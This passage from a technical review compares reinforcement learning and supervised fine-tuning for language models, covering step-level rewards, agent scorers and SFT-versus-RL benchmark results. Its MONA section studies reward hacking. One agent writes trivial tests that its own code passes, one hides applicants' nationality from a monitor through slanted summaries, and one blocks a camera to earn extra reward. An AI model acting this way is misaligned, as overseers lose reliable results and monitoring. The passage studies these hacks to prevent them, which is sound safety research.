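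The comparison clearly shows that the final-answer check should come first. Both ways of using step scores did worse than GRPO without the check, but even the crude product did as well as the best outcome-only method once the check was added.

VeriGate also resists exploitation by a style that raises every step's sum in a group by the same amount, because subtracting the average removes the gain. This protection doesn't extend to uneven gains. Since the method adds up scores, an attempt with more steps can get a higher total. For example, six steps at 0.8 give the first step 4.8, while three steps at 0.9 give it 2.7. On a set of especially hard problems, VeriGate's model got a higher average score from the independent PRM than the model trained on step scores alone, 0.14 against 0.03. But it answered no more of these problems correctly, and both models succeeded in fewer than 2% of attempts.

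### Rewarding resemblance to an expert's step

An expert solution can take the place of a learned scorer. Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, split each expert solution into steps. The model sees the problem and the expert's first few steps, reasons freely, and writes the next step. The reward depends only on how closely that step matches the expert's:

$$R = \frac{2M}{T}$$

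$M$ is the number of matching elements in the two steps, and $T$ is their combined length. An identical step gets a reward of 1, and a step in the wrong format gets −1. GRPO then compares the rewards for several attempts at the same step.

The method takes contexts from the teacher, as in SFT, and actions from the student, as in RL. It gives a signal even on problems the student never solves. But it rewards each step without regard to what happens later and, like SFT, gives the student no practice at recovering from its own mistakes.

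Similarity to the expert's step is a rough measure of correctness. If the expert's next step is "5x = 6x - 14" and the student incorrectly writes "5x = 6x - 7", the steps have 12 and 11 characters and share 10, so the reward is (2 × 10)/(12 + 11), or 0.87. A student that jumps straight to the correct solution, "x = 14", gets only 0.67.

Deng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a dataset of 1,000 difficult problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. The dataset came from the same project as s1. All the methods started from the same model and used the same problems. The average covers seven scores on four mathematics tests. The AIME columns give accuracy over 32 sampled attempts per problem.

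| Training | Average of seven scores | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 10.5% | 7.5% |
| SFT on the full reasoning | 16.6% | 3.9% | 5.4% |
| Outcome RL | 24.5% | 11.1% | 7.4% |
| Resemblance, whole solution at once | 25.9% | 11.7% | 6.9% |
| Resemblance, step by step | 27.6% | 13.2% | 7.1% |
| Resemblance, step by step, then outcome RL | 28.3% | 13.3% | 8.6% |

SFT hurt performance here, although nearly the same data had greatly improved a 32-billion-parameter model. This agrees with earlier evidence that small students struggle with long solutions. Outcome RL made no difference, probably because the model rarely solved these problems.

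The step-by-step method gained 3 points over the untrained model, but part of its lead comes from tests with as few as 30 problems, scored with the model taking its most probable token at each position. When the model made 32 attempts per problem, outcome RL was slightly ahead on two of the three tests. The gain also depended on a filter that skips steps where all attempts get similar rewards. Without the filter, the average was 24.7%.

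Deng and colleagues also applied the method to software repair, using 5,000 successful attempts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their model solved 8.6% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, up from 3.2% before training. An older model trained with SFT from the same starting point solved 4.2%, but its training data was different, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

### Step scores for agents

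An agent's steps are harder to judge than lines of algebra, because some errors are useful. Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, studied agents that analyze data by writing and running code. An agent may guess the name of a column, get an error message and then look up the right name. Existing PRMs gave such steps low scores even in attempts that ended correctly. The PRMs also failed to detect code that runs without an error but produces the wrong result.

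Qiu and colleagues' scorer, DataPRM, has 4 billion parameters and runs its own code to check an agent's work. It gives each step 1 if it is correct, 0.5 if it contains an error the agent can correct, and 0 if it contains one the agent can't recover from. They used it to pick among attempts at DABStep, a set of data-analysis tasks.

| Method of choosing | 4 attempts | 8 attempts | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
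| Majority vote | 34.7% | 37.1% | 38.0% |
| 72-billion-parameter mathematics PRM | 30.2% | 31.3% | 29.1% |
| DataPRM | 37.1% | 39.8% | 40.9% |

The mathematics PRM did worse than a vote and got worse with more attempts, as happens when a scorer overrates some wrong answers. DataPRM beat the vote by about 3 points.

For RL, Qiu and colleagues gave each attempt the reward

$$r = (1-\beta)\, r_{\text{outcome}} + \beta\, \bar r_{\text{steps}}$$

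where $\bar r_{\text{steps}}$ is the average step score and $\beta = 0.5$. They also replaced the score of the last step with the outcome whenever the two disagreed. As a result, a successful attempt always gets more than 0.5 and a failed one always gets less. The step scores can change the ranking only among successes or among failures.

With this reward, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 78.7% on DABench and 64.8% on TableBench, two other data-analysis tests, and did better than the same model trained on outcomes alone. The outcome-only model's answers became less varied after about 200 training steps, and its reward stopped rising.

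In *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a language model scores each of an agent's actions by what happened next, such as an error message or a change on the screen. The reward for a step is the outcome of the whole attempt plus the average of several such scores. GRPO then compares steps at the same position in different attempts, because similar situations are hard to match in real software.

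| Task | Outcome only | Outcome plus step scores |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with tool calls, tested on AIME 2024 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Operating a graphical desktop | 0.31 | 0.33 |

Both gains are small. The first is about two of AIME's 30 problems, and the desktop scores come from the same tasks the model trained on. The reward follows *RLAnything* (2026), which, according to Wang and colleagues, consistently beat outcome-only training in desktop tasks, text games and programming. Judging every step also takes extra computation, which a comparison at equal numbers of attempts doesn't count.

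Deriving step scores from outcomes works less well for agents than for mathematics. When Fan and colleagues applied TIPS to agent tasks, two 4-billion-parameter scorers improved by only 2.5 to 5.4 points at finding the first faulty step, from about 42% accuracy to between 45% and 49%. On mathematics, the same two models gained 14 and 25 points on ProcessBench, though its score isn't directly comparable with the accuracy on agent tasks.

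Their explanation is that a wrong answer in mathematics usually comes from a wrong line, while an agent can fail without taking any clearly wrong step. It may stop before it has enough evidence, or never take an action it needed. They express this as a lower bound on how much the scorer's written reasoning must reveal about the steps:

$$\text{information about steps} \;\ge\; H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R)$$

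$H$ measures uncertainty in bits. $H(D \mid R)$ is how uncertain the outcome $D$ is before the scorer reasons, and $H_b(P_e)$ is the uncertainty that corresponds to the scorer's error rate $P_e$. The last term is how uncertain the outcome remains even if one knows the correct label $Y$ of every step.

An outcome that starts at 50–50 has 1 bit of uncertainty, and a scorer with a 10% error rate subtracts 0.47 bits from the bound. If the step labels fully determine the outcome, the reasoning must contain at least 0.53 bits of information about the steps. If attempts still fail 30% of the time after all the labels are known, the last term is 0.88 bits, so the bound is negative and guarantees nothing.

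### When step rewards keep the best outcome

A step reward can be accurate about every step and still teach the wrong behavior, because the action that looks best now may lead to a worse result. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, a paper from October 2026, state exactly when this can't happen. Let $h$ be everything that has happened so far. Let $\mathcal{A}^*_{\text{step}}(h)$ be the actions that lead to the highest total step reward if the agent continues as well as possible, and $\mathcal{A}^*_{\text{out}}(h)$ the actions that lead to the best expected final outcome. Every policy that maximizes the step rewards also maximizes the outcome if and only if

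$$\mathcal{A}^*_{\text{step}}(h) \subseteq \mathcal{A}^*_{\text{out}}(h) \quad \text{for every } h$$

The scores themselves don't have to match the outcome. Only the top-ranked actions do. Suppose a bug-fixing agent has two possible first actions:

| First action | Score now | Score of the next step | Chance of fixing the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the line named in the error message | 0.8 | 0.2 | 40% |
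| Reproduce the bug | 0.3 | 0.9 | 70% |

If each action gets credit only for its own score, the agent learns to edit at once, which is the worse choice. If each action also gets full credit for later scores, editing at once totals 1.0 and reproducing the bug totals 1.2, so the agent learns to reproduce the bug. With partial credit $\gamma$ for the next step, the totals are $0.8 + 0.2\gamma$ and $0.3 + 0.9\gamma$, so reproducing the bug has the higher total only if $\gamma$ is above 0.71. Even full credit would fail if the judge gave the step after reproducing the bug 0.6 instead of 0.9, because the total would drop to 0.9 and the agent would again learn to edit at once.

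Adding the outcome to the reward helps, but an approach that succeeds less often can still get a higher reward. Under Qiu and colleagues' formula, an approach that succeeds 40% of the time with an average step score of 0.9 gets an average reward of 0.65, while one that succeeds 50% of the time with an average step score of 0.6 gets 0.55.

Potential-based shaping estimates how promising each situation is and rewards each step by the change in that estimate. Over an attempt, these rewards add up to the last estimate minus the first. If all finished attempts get the same last estimate, the total doesn't depend on the actions, so adding it to the outcome reward doesn't change how the attempts rank.

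Wu and colleagues tested the condition on a task where an agent has to guess a hidden item and can pay for clues first. The task is small enough to compute the best action exactly. Small transformers trained on the outcome behaved most like the optimal planner, while those trained on the immediate progress of each step behaved most like a rule that looks only one step ahead. As Wu and colleagues gradually increased the credit for later progress, the models' choices switched from the one-step rule to the planner at a credit between 0.5 and 0.7. The condition began to hold in all their test situations at a credit between 0.90 and 0.95, and the results stopped improving beyond that. A pretrained 1.5-billion-parameter language model given the same task in ordinary English showed the same contrast between outcome and one-step rewards.

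Wu and colleagues wrote their step scores by hand. A learned scorer adds the risk that training steers the model into situations where the scorer is wrong, as in Agrawal and colleagues' experiment. In a real software project nobody can compute the best action at every point, so developers can't verify the condition directly. They can instead check whether the success rate rises with the step scores, and stop trusting the scores if it doesn't.

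## Training each step on approval alone

An early step, such as reproducing a bug, may help only several turns later. Training can reward that step using the scores and test results that follow, or using only a judge's estimate of how much the step will help. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested the second approach at Google DeepMind. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, because training optimizes one step at a time while the judge considers later effects.

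Training each step on approval alone is meant to improve safety. Outcome RL can teach reward hacking, which is behavior that earns a high reward in a way the developers didn't want. A hack that takes several steps is hard to detect because each step may look harmless. If early steps get no credit for later rewards, training doesn't reinforce them for setting up a hack. For the same reason, it can't teach the model useful preparation that the judge fails to recognize.

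### The two objectives

At step $i$, the agent is in state $s_i$ and takes action $a$. The two methods look for the action that maximizes

$$\text{Ordinary RL:}\quad r(s_i,a) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big]$$

$$\text{MONA:}\quad r^I(s_i,a) + r^A(s_i,a)$$

In ordinary RL, $r$ is the reward at each step, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. In MONA, $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval, which is the judge's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The approval replaces the sum of later rewards.

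In the bug-fixing example, a judge who knows each first action's chance of success gives approvals of 0.7 for reproducing the bug and 0.4 for editing at once. In one attempt, the agent reproduces the bug but fails to fix it. In another, it edits at once and happens to fix the bug. Outcome RL credits the first steps with 0 and 1, while MONA credits them with 0.7 and 0.4. MONA's signal is less noisy, but if the judge ranks the actions in the wrong order, test results won't correct it.

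The agent still works through the whole task during training. The software then cuts each rollout into one-step episodes, adds the approval, and runs the usual RL update on them.

VeriGate and DataPRM, by contrast, let later step scores or the final outcome affect each step's credit. MONA also requires that the judge's score not depend on what actually happened after the step, which excludes labels derived from final answers, like Math-Shepherd's.

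### Three tasks with a built-in way to cheat

Farquhar and colleagues built three tasks in which an agent can raise its reward by cheating over several steps. To isolate the effect of MONA's short horizon, they trained agents with ordinary RL on the same rewards.

**Writing tests, then code.** Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, reads a programming problem, writes ten tests for it, and then writes a program. A fixed copy of the model checks whether each test is valid and correct, but not whether the tests cover the problem. The program's reward is the share of the model's own tests that it passes, minus a penalty for length.

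Suppose a program passes all ten tests in an easy set but only seven of ten in a more varied set, and the judge rates both sets equally. Ordinary RL gives the easy set 0.3 more credit because the program scored higher on it, while MONA gives both sets the same credit. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary RL agent answered a sorting problem with ten copies of one test, which used an already sorted list, and a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Across ten runs of each method, ordinary RL scored higher on the agent's own tests, and MONA scored higher on separate, high-quality tests.

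The judge didn't have to detect the cheating, but it also gave no credit for varied tests, so the variety in the MONA agent's tests probably came from habits the model already had. Farquhar and colleagues prompted the model to act as a bad programmer because, they say, MONA would otherwise have taught it nothing new on problems this simple. The model may therefore have mostly recovered skills that the prompt had suppressed.

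**Loan applications.** The same model summarizes an application and then accepts or rejects it using only the summary. A monitor penalizes summaries that mention or hint at the applicant's nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicts the right label and the applicant's cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average reward without using nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

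Ordinary RL scored well above that and almost never triggered the monitor. The agent had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for English applicants, whose correct label was always "reject", than for Welsh ones. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, its reward fell sharply. MONA scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference.

The monitor's penalty didn't cause the concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed its sign and rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, but the ordinary RL agent still hid it. They suspect the model already tended to avoid the subject and that this shaped what it tried during training.

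In the Camera Dropbox task, an agent on a 4-by-4 grid earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per move. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so the agent is meant to earn the reward only once. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push in both boxes. The approval was the value of each position under an ideal policy that already solved the task as intended.

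Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated the final rates for the neural-network agents from data that DeepMind had released:

| Method | Intended behavior | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 7.7% | 91.5% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 99.9% | 0% |

MONA could also remove the cheating after an agent had learned it. Farquhar and colleagues applied MONA training to an agent that always blocked the camera, and the agent learned the intended behavior instead.

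MONA did better than ordinary RL on the intended goal in all three tasks and scored lower only on the reward that the developers measured. But in each task that reward had a flaw that ordinary RL could exploit, so the comparisons provide little evidence about what MONA loses when the reward is reliable. The two methods came closest to a tie in an auction game that Farquhar and colleagues left out of the main paper. Both taught the agents to bid up to their limits, because ordinary RL never settled on the more profitable strategy of cooperating. The two language-model tasks also have only two steps each, so they provide little evidence about tasks with dozens of turns.

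### Less informed approval and longer horizons

Camera Dropbox is small enough that experiments can vary the approval and the horizon separately. An intermediate form of MONA credits an action only with the rewards of the next $M$ steps. Setting $M = 1$ gives MONA, and setting $M$ to the episode length gives ordinary RL.

With perfect approval, the agent behaved as intended at $M = 1$ and began to block the camera as $M$ grew. When Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, and more noise meant a longer horizon. This makes sense because a move in the wrong direction wastes two moves and lowers the value of the position by only 0.02, so even modest noise can hide the difference between a good move and a bad one.

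With no approval, the agent also needed a longer horizon, since a short one doesn't reach the moment when the box drops into the hole. But the agent cheated less without approval than with very noisy approval. At most noise levels, the agent still usually did the task without cheating in a middle range of horizons. Blocking the camera takes extra moves, so a horizon can be long enough to include the first box but too short for the full hack. When Farquhar and colleagues changed the task so that blocking the camera took up to three boxes, the safe range became wider. In a real task, developers wouldn't know how many steps a hack takes.

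An agent with a longer horizon doesn't always earn more, either. Farquhar and colleagues gave a three-step example where an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. The one-step agent takes the better path because its first step happens to look good immediately, while an attractive second step on the other path misleads the two-step agent.

The cheating returned when approval was based on outcomes. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model make a decision from each summary and used the reward for that decision as the approval. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen copy to the right label, so nationality again affected the decisions. The agent no longer got credit for its own later step, but it could still earn approval by influencing the frozen copy's decision.

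Heath replaced the perfect approval in Camera Dropbox with a learned judge. Two simple classifiers estimated the chances that an action belonged to intended behavior and to cheating, and the approval was the difference between them. The best agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of attempts. This is weak evidence about learned judges, because that agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings were run only once. Heath points out that an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to cheat.

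### What shorter rollouts lose

In *From Player to Master*, Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared training on short and long rollouts, but with game results as the reward instead of approval. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model to keep notes on an opponent in rock-paper-scissors or two-player poker. After each game, the model updates its notes, and a second, fixed model uses them in the next game.

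Cai and colleagues trained one version on 2-turn rollouts and another on 5-turn rollouts, then had both play ten games in a row. The 5-turn version accumulated higher scores, with a lead that appeared after the first few games and kept growing. They conclude that longer rollouts teach the model to maintain beliefs about an opponent and revise them when new evidence contradicts them.

Both versions credited each update only with the result of the next game, so the experiment varied how long the model practiced, not how far back reward was credited. If a turn is one game, a 2-turn rollout contains a single update, which starts from empty notes, so the model would never practice revising notes it had already written. MONA doesn't have this problem, because its agents can work through the whole task while training credits each step separately.

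A second experiment did change how far back reward flows. Cai and colleagues measured the average number of poker chips won per game over five games.

| Training | Chips per game |
|---|---|
| No notes | −1.36 |
| Notes, credited with the results of all later games | 0.61 |
| Notes, credited with the next game only | 2.03 |

Training on the next game alone gained 3.39 chips over playing without notes, and training on all later games gained 1.97. The longer version often collapsed partway through training, which Cai and colleagues attribute to the random cards in later games adding noise to the credit for each update. Both versions used the same reward source, so this is the cleaner test of myopic credit, which did better here. It might do worse in a game where the best update has the player sacrifice one game to learn how the opponent reacts, because next-game credit would discourage that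 update.

### Can a good enough judge remove the cost?

Farquhar and colleagues prove that, in theory, MONA finds the best possible policy if the approval equals the expected future reward after the action, assuming that the agent then continues as well as possible. The immediate reward plus this approval is exactly the quantity that ordinary RL tries to estimate, so maximizing it at every step gives the same policy.

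But to give that approval, the judge has to know how well the best policy would do from every situation the agent might reach. In Camera Dropbox, the researchers could compute this because they had already solved the task. A judge that knows this much about software repair could fix the bugs itself. The proof shows that the agent is limited by what the judge knows, not by the short horizon itself.

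A second theorem covers less capable judges. If the approval equals the expected reward when a particular expert takes over after the action, the trained agent does at least as well as that expert. MONA can do better than a perfect copy of the expert because at every step it chooses the action that gives the expert the best position to continue from.

The difference from ordinary RL shows up when a step is useful only if the agent follows it in a way that the expert wouldn't. Suppose an agent can begin a bug fix in three ways:

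| First step | Success if the expert continues | Best success the agent could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Edit at once | 40% | 40% |
| Reproduce the bug | 70% | 70% |
| Write a program that generates unusual inputs | 30% | 90% |

A judge with the expert's knowledge gives the third option the lowest approval, so MONA teaches the agent to reproduce the bug and reaches 70%. The third option also becomes rarer in training, so the agent has fewer chances to learn how to use it. Outcome RL can reach 90% if some of its attempts choose the third option and follow it up well. Outcome RL updates its estimates as the agent improves, whereas MONA's estimates improve only when the judge does.

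In 2016, AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that top players at first took for a mistake and later recognized as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn. Because it would also make a system less likely to learn harmful strategies that people can't understand, they recommended it in 2025 for future systems with far greater abilities than humans, but not for the systems of the time.

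Several methods could help the judge recognize more useful steps, but each has a drawback. The agent could explain its plan before the judge scores it, but it might then persuade the judge to approve a bad plan. The judge could also consult a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market. In the loan task, however, traders might notice the hidden nationality signal and correctly predict a high reward, and the judge would then approve the hack without understanding it.

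MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, an agent could write code that checks for each known test input and returns the stored answer. Developers can make steps smaller so that the judge can assess each one more reliably, but smaller steps leave more of the planning to the judge.

In a post about the paper, also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah expect the method to produce agents that often look worse than those trained with ordinary RL and the same amount of supervision. In the comments, a reader asked whether an agent trained this way to use a computer would merely learn to impress its judge. Someone, apparently Shah, replied that occasional errors would matter little, because a judge that approves a click on the wrong link can approve going back on the next step. Letting the judge see the immediate result of each action would also prevent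 many such errors, according to the reply. The commenter expected the agent to be somewhat inefficient but still useful, and took no position on how it would compare with one trained by outcome RL.

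## Rewarding only the final result in mathematics and programming

Training on a check of the final answer can reinforce any steps that end in a correct answer, whereas MONA limits a model to steps that its judge can recognize as useful. *DeepSeek-R1* describes how DeepSeek-AI tested how far this check can take a large model by training DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a base model with GRPO and no SFT. The run took 10,400 training steps of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts at roughly 208,000 problems. By the end, the model scored 77.9% per attempt on AIME 2024 and 86.7% with a majority vote over 16 attempts.

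The reward did not depend on how readable the reasoning was, and the model occasionally mixed English and Chinese in one solution. DeepSeek-AI therefore combined several methods to train its final model, DeepSeek-R1, the best-known model associated with outcome RL. It used SFT on a few thousand examples, then RL, then SFT on filtered attempts and other data, and then a second round of RL. It also rewarded the model for the share of words in the right language, which slightly lowered performance.

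### The same starting model trained both ways

DeepSeek-AI also found that a 32-billion-parameter model gained more from copying DeepSeek-R1's solutions than from its own RL. This favors copying for a developer who has a strong teacher model. But R1 had learned its strategies through RL, so the result is weak evidence about how imitation without a teacher would compare with RL.

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) tests whether gains from SFT and RL carry over to changed versions of two tasks, an arithmetic card game (GeneralPoints) and visual navigation (V-IRL). Gains from RL carried over to rules the models hadn't trained on and to changes in the images, while gains from SFT mostly didn't. However, the RL runs started from models that had gone through SFT, which they needed to produce answers in a stable format, so the experiment compares SFT with SFT followed by RL.

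In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) applied SFT and RL separately to the same 14-billion-parameter base model, using 47,000 mathematics problems. For SFT, a 32-billion-parameter teacher solved the problems twice, once in thinking mode, which produces long reasoning before the answer, and once with that mode off. They kept the correct solutions and trained a separate model on each set. For RL, they used GRPO with a reward for correct answers only.

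| Test | Base | SFT, thinking on | SFT, thinking off | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of four tests | 27.7% | 49.8% | 32.3% | 53.8% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 48.7% | 57.7% |
| LiveCodeBench, version 2 | 29.7% | 21.9% | 23.5% | 40.6% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 69.3% | 65.4% |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 37.6% | 34.8% | 35.0% | 40.2% |
| Non-reasoning, average of four tests | 45.7% | 21.1% | 29.0% | 53.2% |

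In mathematics, SFT on the long solutions recovered 85% of RL's gain. RL's lead on GPQA was 1.8 points, or about four of 198 questions, which could easily be noise. On LiveCodeBench, RL scored 17.1 points above the better SFT model but only 10.9 above the base model, because SFT lowered the base model's score by 6.2 points. The planning scores are probably weak evidence about either method. The base score of 10.7% on multiple-choice questions suggests that the untrained model often failed to give a readable answer, and all three kinds of training fixed that.

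The non-reasoning tests cover following instructions, answering questions in a conversation, spotting false statements and common sense about time. RL's lead there is large, but three differences between the runs make it hard to interpret:

- SFT learned from full solutions by a stronger model, while RL saw only the correct answers.
- SFT used a learning rate 50 times as high. Piskorz and colleagues had found that a higher learning rate can cause forgetting regardless of who wrote the training text.
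- Long reasoning can lower a score on these tests without any loss of knowledge. The released Qwen3-14B, a different model built on the same base, scored 90.5% on instruction following with its thinking mode off and 42.9% with it on. Its parameters were the same in both cases.

The SFT model that had copied long reasoning scored 42.3% on the same test, close to the released model's score in thinking mode. Style can't explain everything, though, because the model that had copied solutions without long reasoning scored slightly lower, at 41.4%.

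A second pair of models gave similar results. Huan and colleagues took General-Reasoner, a 14-billion-parameter model that another group had trained with RL, and trained an SFT counterpart on the same 232,000 problems. The two models did about equally well in mathematics, averaging 41.7% for SFT and 40.0% for RL. The RL model did better on the other reasoning tests, averaging 52.0% against 42.0% for SFT, and on the non-reasoning tests, averaging 45.9% against 23.3%. The base model averaged 45.7% on the non-reasoning tests, so RL preserved these abilities without improving them.

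Huan and colleagues also examined released models, which differ in their starting points and training data. All nine SFT models and one of the six RL models got worse on non-reasoning tests. That RL model, DAPO-Qwen-32B, had also improved most in competition mathematics, from 10.7% to 57.0% on AIME 2024. The other five RL models gained no more than about 12 points, so some of them may have forgotten little because training had barely changed them. But Huan and colleagues' own RL model gained 42.7 points on AIME 2024 and still improved on the non-reasoning tests.

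The paper's summary measure, the Transferability Index, divides a model's average relative gain in other subjects by its relative gain in mathematics. It can mislead in the same way as the recovered share. The SFT model that gained least in mathematics has by far the highest index for other reasoning, 741.5 against 79.6 for RL, because the index divides by that small gain and the model's planning score started near 10%.

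### Why RL changes the model less

Huan and colleagues measured how far each method moved the model from its base. They had the trained models write answers, then checked how highly the base model would have ranked each token. The average rank differed by 0.98 places for the RL model and 10.6 for the SFT model trained on solutions without long reasoning. The KL divergence from the base model on mathematics was 0.084 for RL and 0.372 for the same SFT model. On instruction following, it was 0.019 for RL and 0.283 for SFT.

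In one test, the models were asked to write a job resignation email. The RL model wrote it, but the SFT model trained to imitate long reasoning went over the instructions repetitively for more than 3,000 tokens and never produced the email.

The size of the updates helps explain this difference. SFT raises the score of each token in the teacher's solution in proportion to one minus the token's current probability. Suppose a model starts its solutions with "So" 90% of the time and with "Hmm" 1% of the time. If the teacher's solution starts with "Hmm", SFT raises that token's score in proportion to 0.99, even if the opening has no effect on the answer. In RL, the model usually writes "So", and the update is proportional to only 0.1 times the advantage. If the opening doesn't affect the answer, the advantage is positive in some attempts and negative in others, so the updates mostly cancel out.

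*SRFT* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. SFT changed the probabilities of tokens throughout an answer, while RL changed those of a small subset of tokens and left numbers and statements in proofs largely alone.

The parameters show a similar difference. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* that SFT changed the parameters much more than RL in every layer. They tested how much of each change the model needed, using the same learning rate and amount of data for both methods. When they discarded a random half of the gradient at every step, the final average fell by 0.7 points for SFT and 4.2 for RL. When they undid a random half of the parameter changes after training, SFT fell from 29.3% to 28.4% and RL from 35.5% to 29.9%.

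Yuan and colleagues conclude that SFT makes many redundant changes, while RL makes small changes that mostly matter. This would also explain why SFT can erase what a model learned through RL. They caution that the effect might reverse if RL made the larger updates.

### Problems that RL alone doesn't learn

Staying close to the base model is a disadvantage when the base model can't solve the problem. *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2025) trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and another with SFT on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, using 8,000 problems. The researchers sorted 1,000 validation problems by how many of eight attempts the base model got right.

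RL did better than SFT on problems that the model had solved at least three times in eight attempts, but worse on those it had never solved. SFT also made the model fail at some problems it had solved before, which rarely happened with RL. A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails all eight 43% of the time, so the hardest group probably included some problems that RL could learn from. Even so, RL improved results on that group less than SFT did.

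Ma and colleagues' method, ReLIFT, uses a teacher's solution when every attempt in a group fails and GRPO therefore gets no signal:

1. The model makes eight attempts at each problem, and GRPO trains on them as usual.
2. If all eight fail, a correct solution by DeepSeek-R1 goes into a buffer.
3. When the buffer holds 64 solutions, the model takes one SFT step on them and then returns to RL.

In 600 RL steps, ReLIFT used 8,640 teacher solutions, enough for 135 SFT steps. The next table gives the average accuracy over five mathematics tests and MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge and reasoning test. The GPU-hours exclude the compute for training DeepSeek-R1.

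| Training | Average accuracy | Tokens per answer | GPU-hours | Teacher solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4% | 1,542 | 0 | 0 |
| RL | 46.9% | 2,175 | 320 | 0 |
| SFT | 49.0% | 5,533 | 64 | 46,000 |
| SFT, then RL | 50.7% | 3,845 | 456 | 46,000 |
| SFT on fewer solutions, then RL | 50.8% | 4,534 | 508 | 8,640 |
| ReLIFT | 52.6% | 3,502 | 416 | 8,640 |

SFT scored higher than RL with a fifth of the compute, and its recovered share is 114%. ReLIFT scored 3.6 points higher than SFT but used 6.5 times as much compute. ReLIFT's lead over RL combines the effects of adding SFT steps and adding information from a much stronger teacher.

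The choice of problems for SFT mattered. When Ma and colleagues filled the buffer with randomly chosen easier problems, the average fell to 45.5%, below RL alone. When they took an SFT step after every RL step, accuracy fell to 23.8%. Buffer size and difficulty threshold also made a difference. After 400 steps, accuracy on the five mathematics tests was about 49% with the best combinations of the two and about 39–41% with the worst.

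ReLIFT also beat both SFT and RL on two other Qwen models, by 1.0 to 3.9 points. With Llama-3.1-8B, it averaged 17.3%, higher than SFT's 13.2% and RL's 14.6%. That was still lower than the 20.5% scored by the released instruction-following version of the model, which had none of this training.

### Combining the two stages

The order of SFT and RL has a large effect. Fu and colleagues' base model averaged 34.0% on five mathematics tests, and 49.4% after RL. Applying SFT to the RL model erased most of that gain, lowering the score to 37.4%. Adding a penalty for drifting from the earlier model raised this only to 38.3%. Applying SFT first and then RL produced a score of 52.5%.

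Three groups measured what RL adds after SFT, all using the same 7-billion-parameter base model and a collection of about 46,000 problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1.

| Comparison | Base | RL only | SFT only | SFT, then RL | Gain from the RL stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, six tests | 31.4% | 46.9% | 49.0% | 50.7% | 1.7 |
| Yuan and colleagues, same six tests | 19.3% | 45.5% | 48.9% | 49.3% | 0.4 |
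| Fu and colleagues, analysis of training order, five tests | 34.0% | 49.4% | 47.3% | 52.5% | 5.2 |
| Fu and colleagues, main results, same five tests | 23.5% | 49.3% | 54.3% | 54.5% | 0.2 |

Ma and colleagues' RL stage added 0.2 to 5.2 points, far less than the 8 to 16 points Liu and colleagues gained on individual tests with AceReason-Nemotron 1.1. Liu and colleagues raised the length limit over successive RL stages, while Ma and colleagues trained for 300 steps with a single limit of 8,192 tokens. These experiments don't show whether longer training or a higher limit would close the gap.

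Scores for the same model also vary between evaluations. One untrained model scored 31.4% in one study and 19.3% in another on the same six tests, and both 34.0% and 23.5% within Fu and colleagues' paper. In that paper, SFT trailed RL in one comparison and led in the other. Differences in prompts could be one cause. Yuan and colleagues found that their method lost about 10 points when they switched to simpler prompts. Small differences between methods are therefore meaningful only within one table, and even there a single run may not be enough to rank them.

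Several groups have tried to get more from imitation and reinforcement learning by running them at the same time. SRFT, from Fu and colleagues, adds the teacher's solutions to the group of attempts that GRPO compares. If the model fails all eight attempts at a problem, ordinary GRPO gets no signal because every attempt has the same reward. Adding one correct teacher solution raises the mean reward to 1/9, which gives the teacher's solution an advantage of 2.83 and each failed attempt −0.35.

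SRFT also adds an SFT loss on the same solutions, with a weight of

$$w = 0.5\,e^{-H}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, a measure of its uncertainty. The weight is 0.5 when the model is certain and 0.18 when $H = 1$, so the SFT loss has less influence while the model is unsure. Fu and colleagues report an average of 59.5%, compared with 54.5% for SFT followed by RL. Replacing this weight with a fixed value of 1 lowered the score by 4 points.

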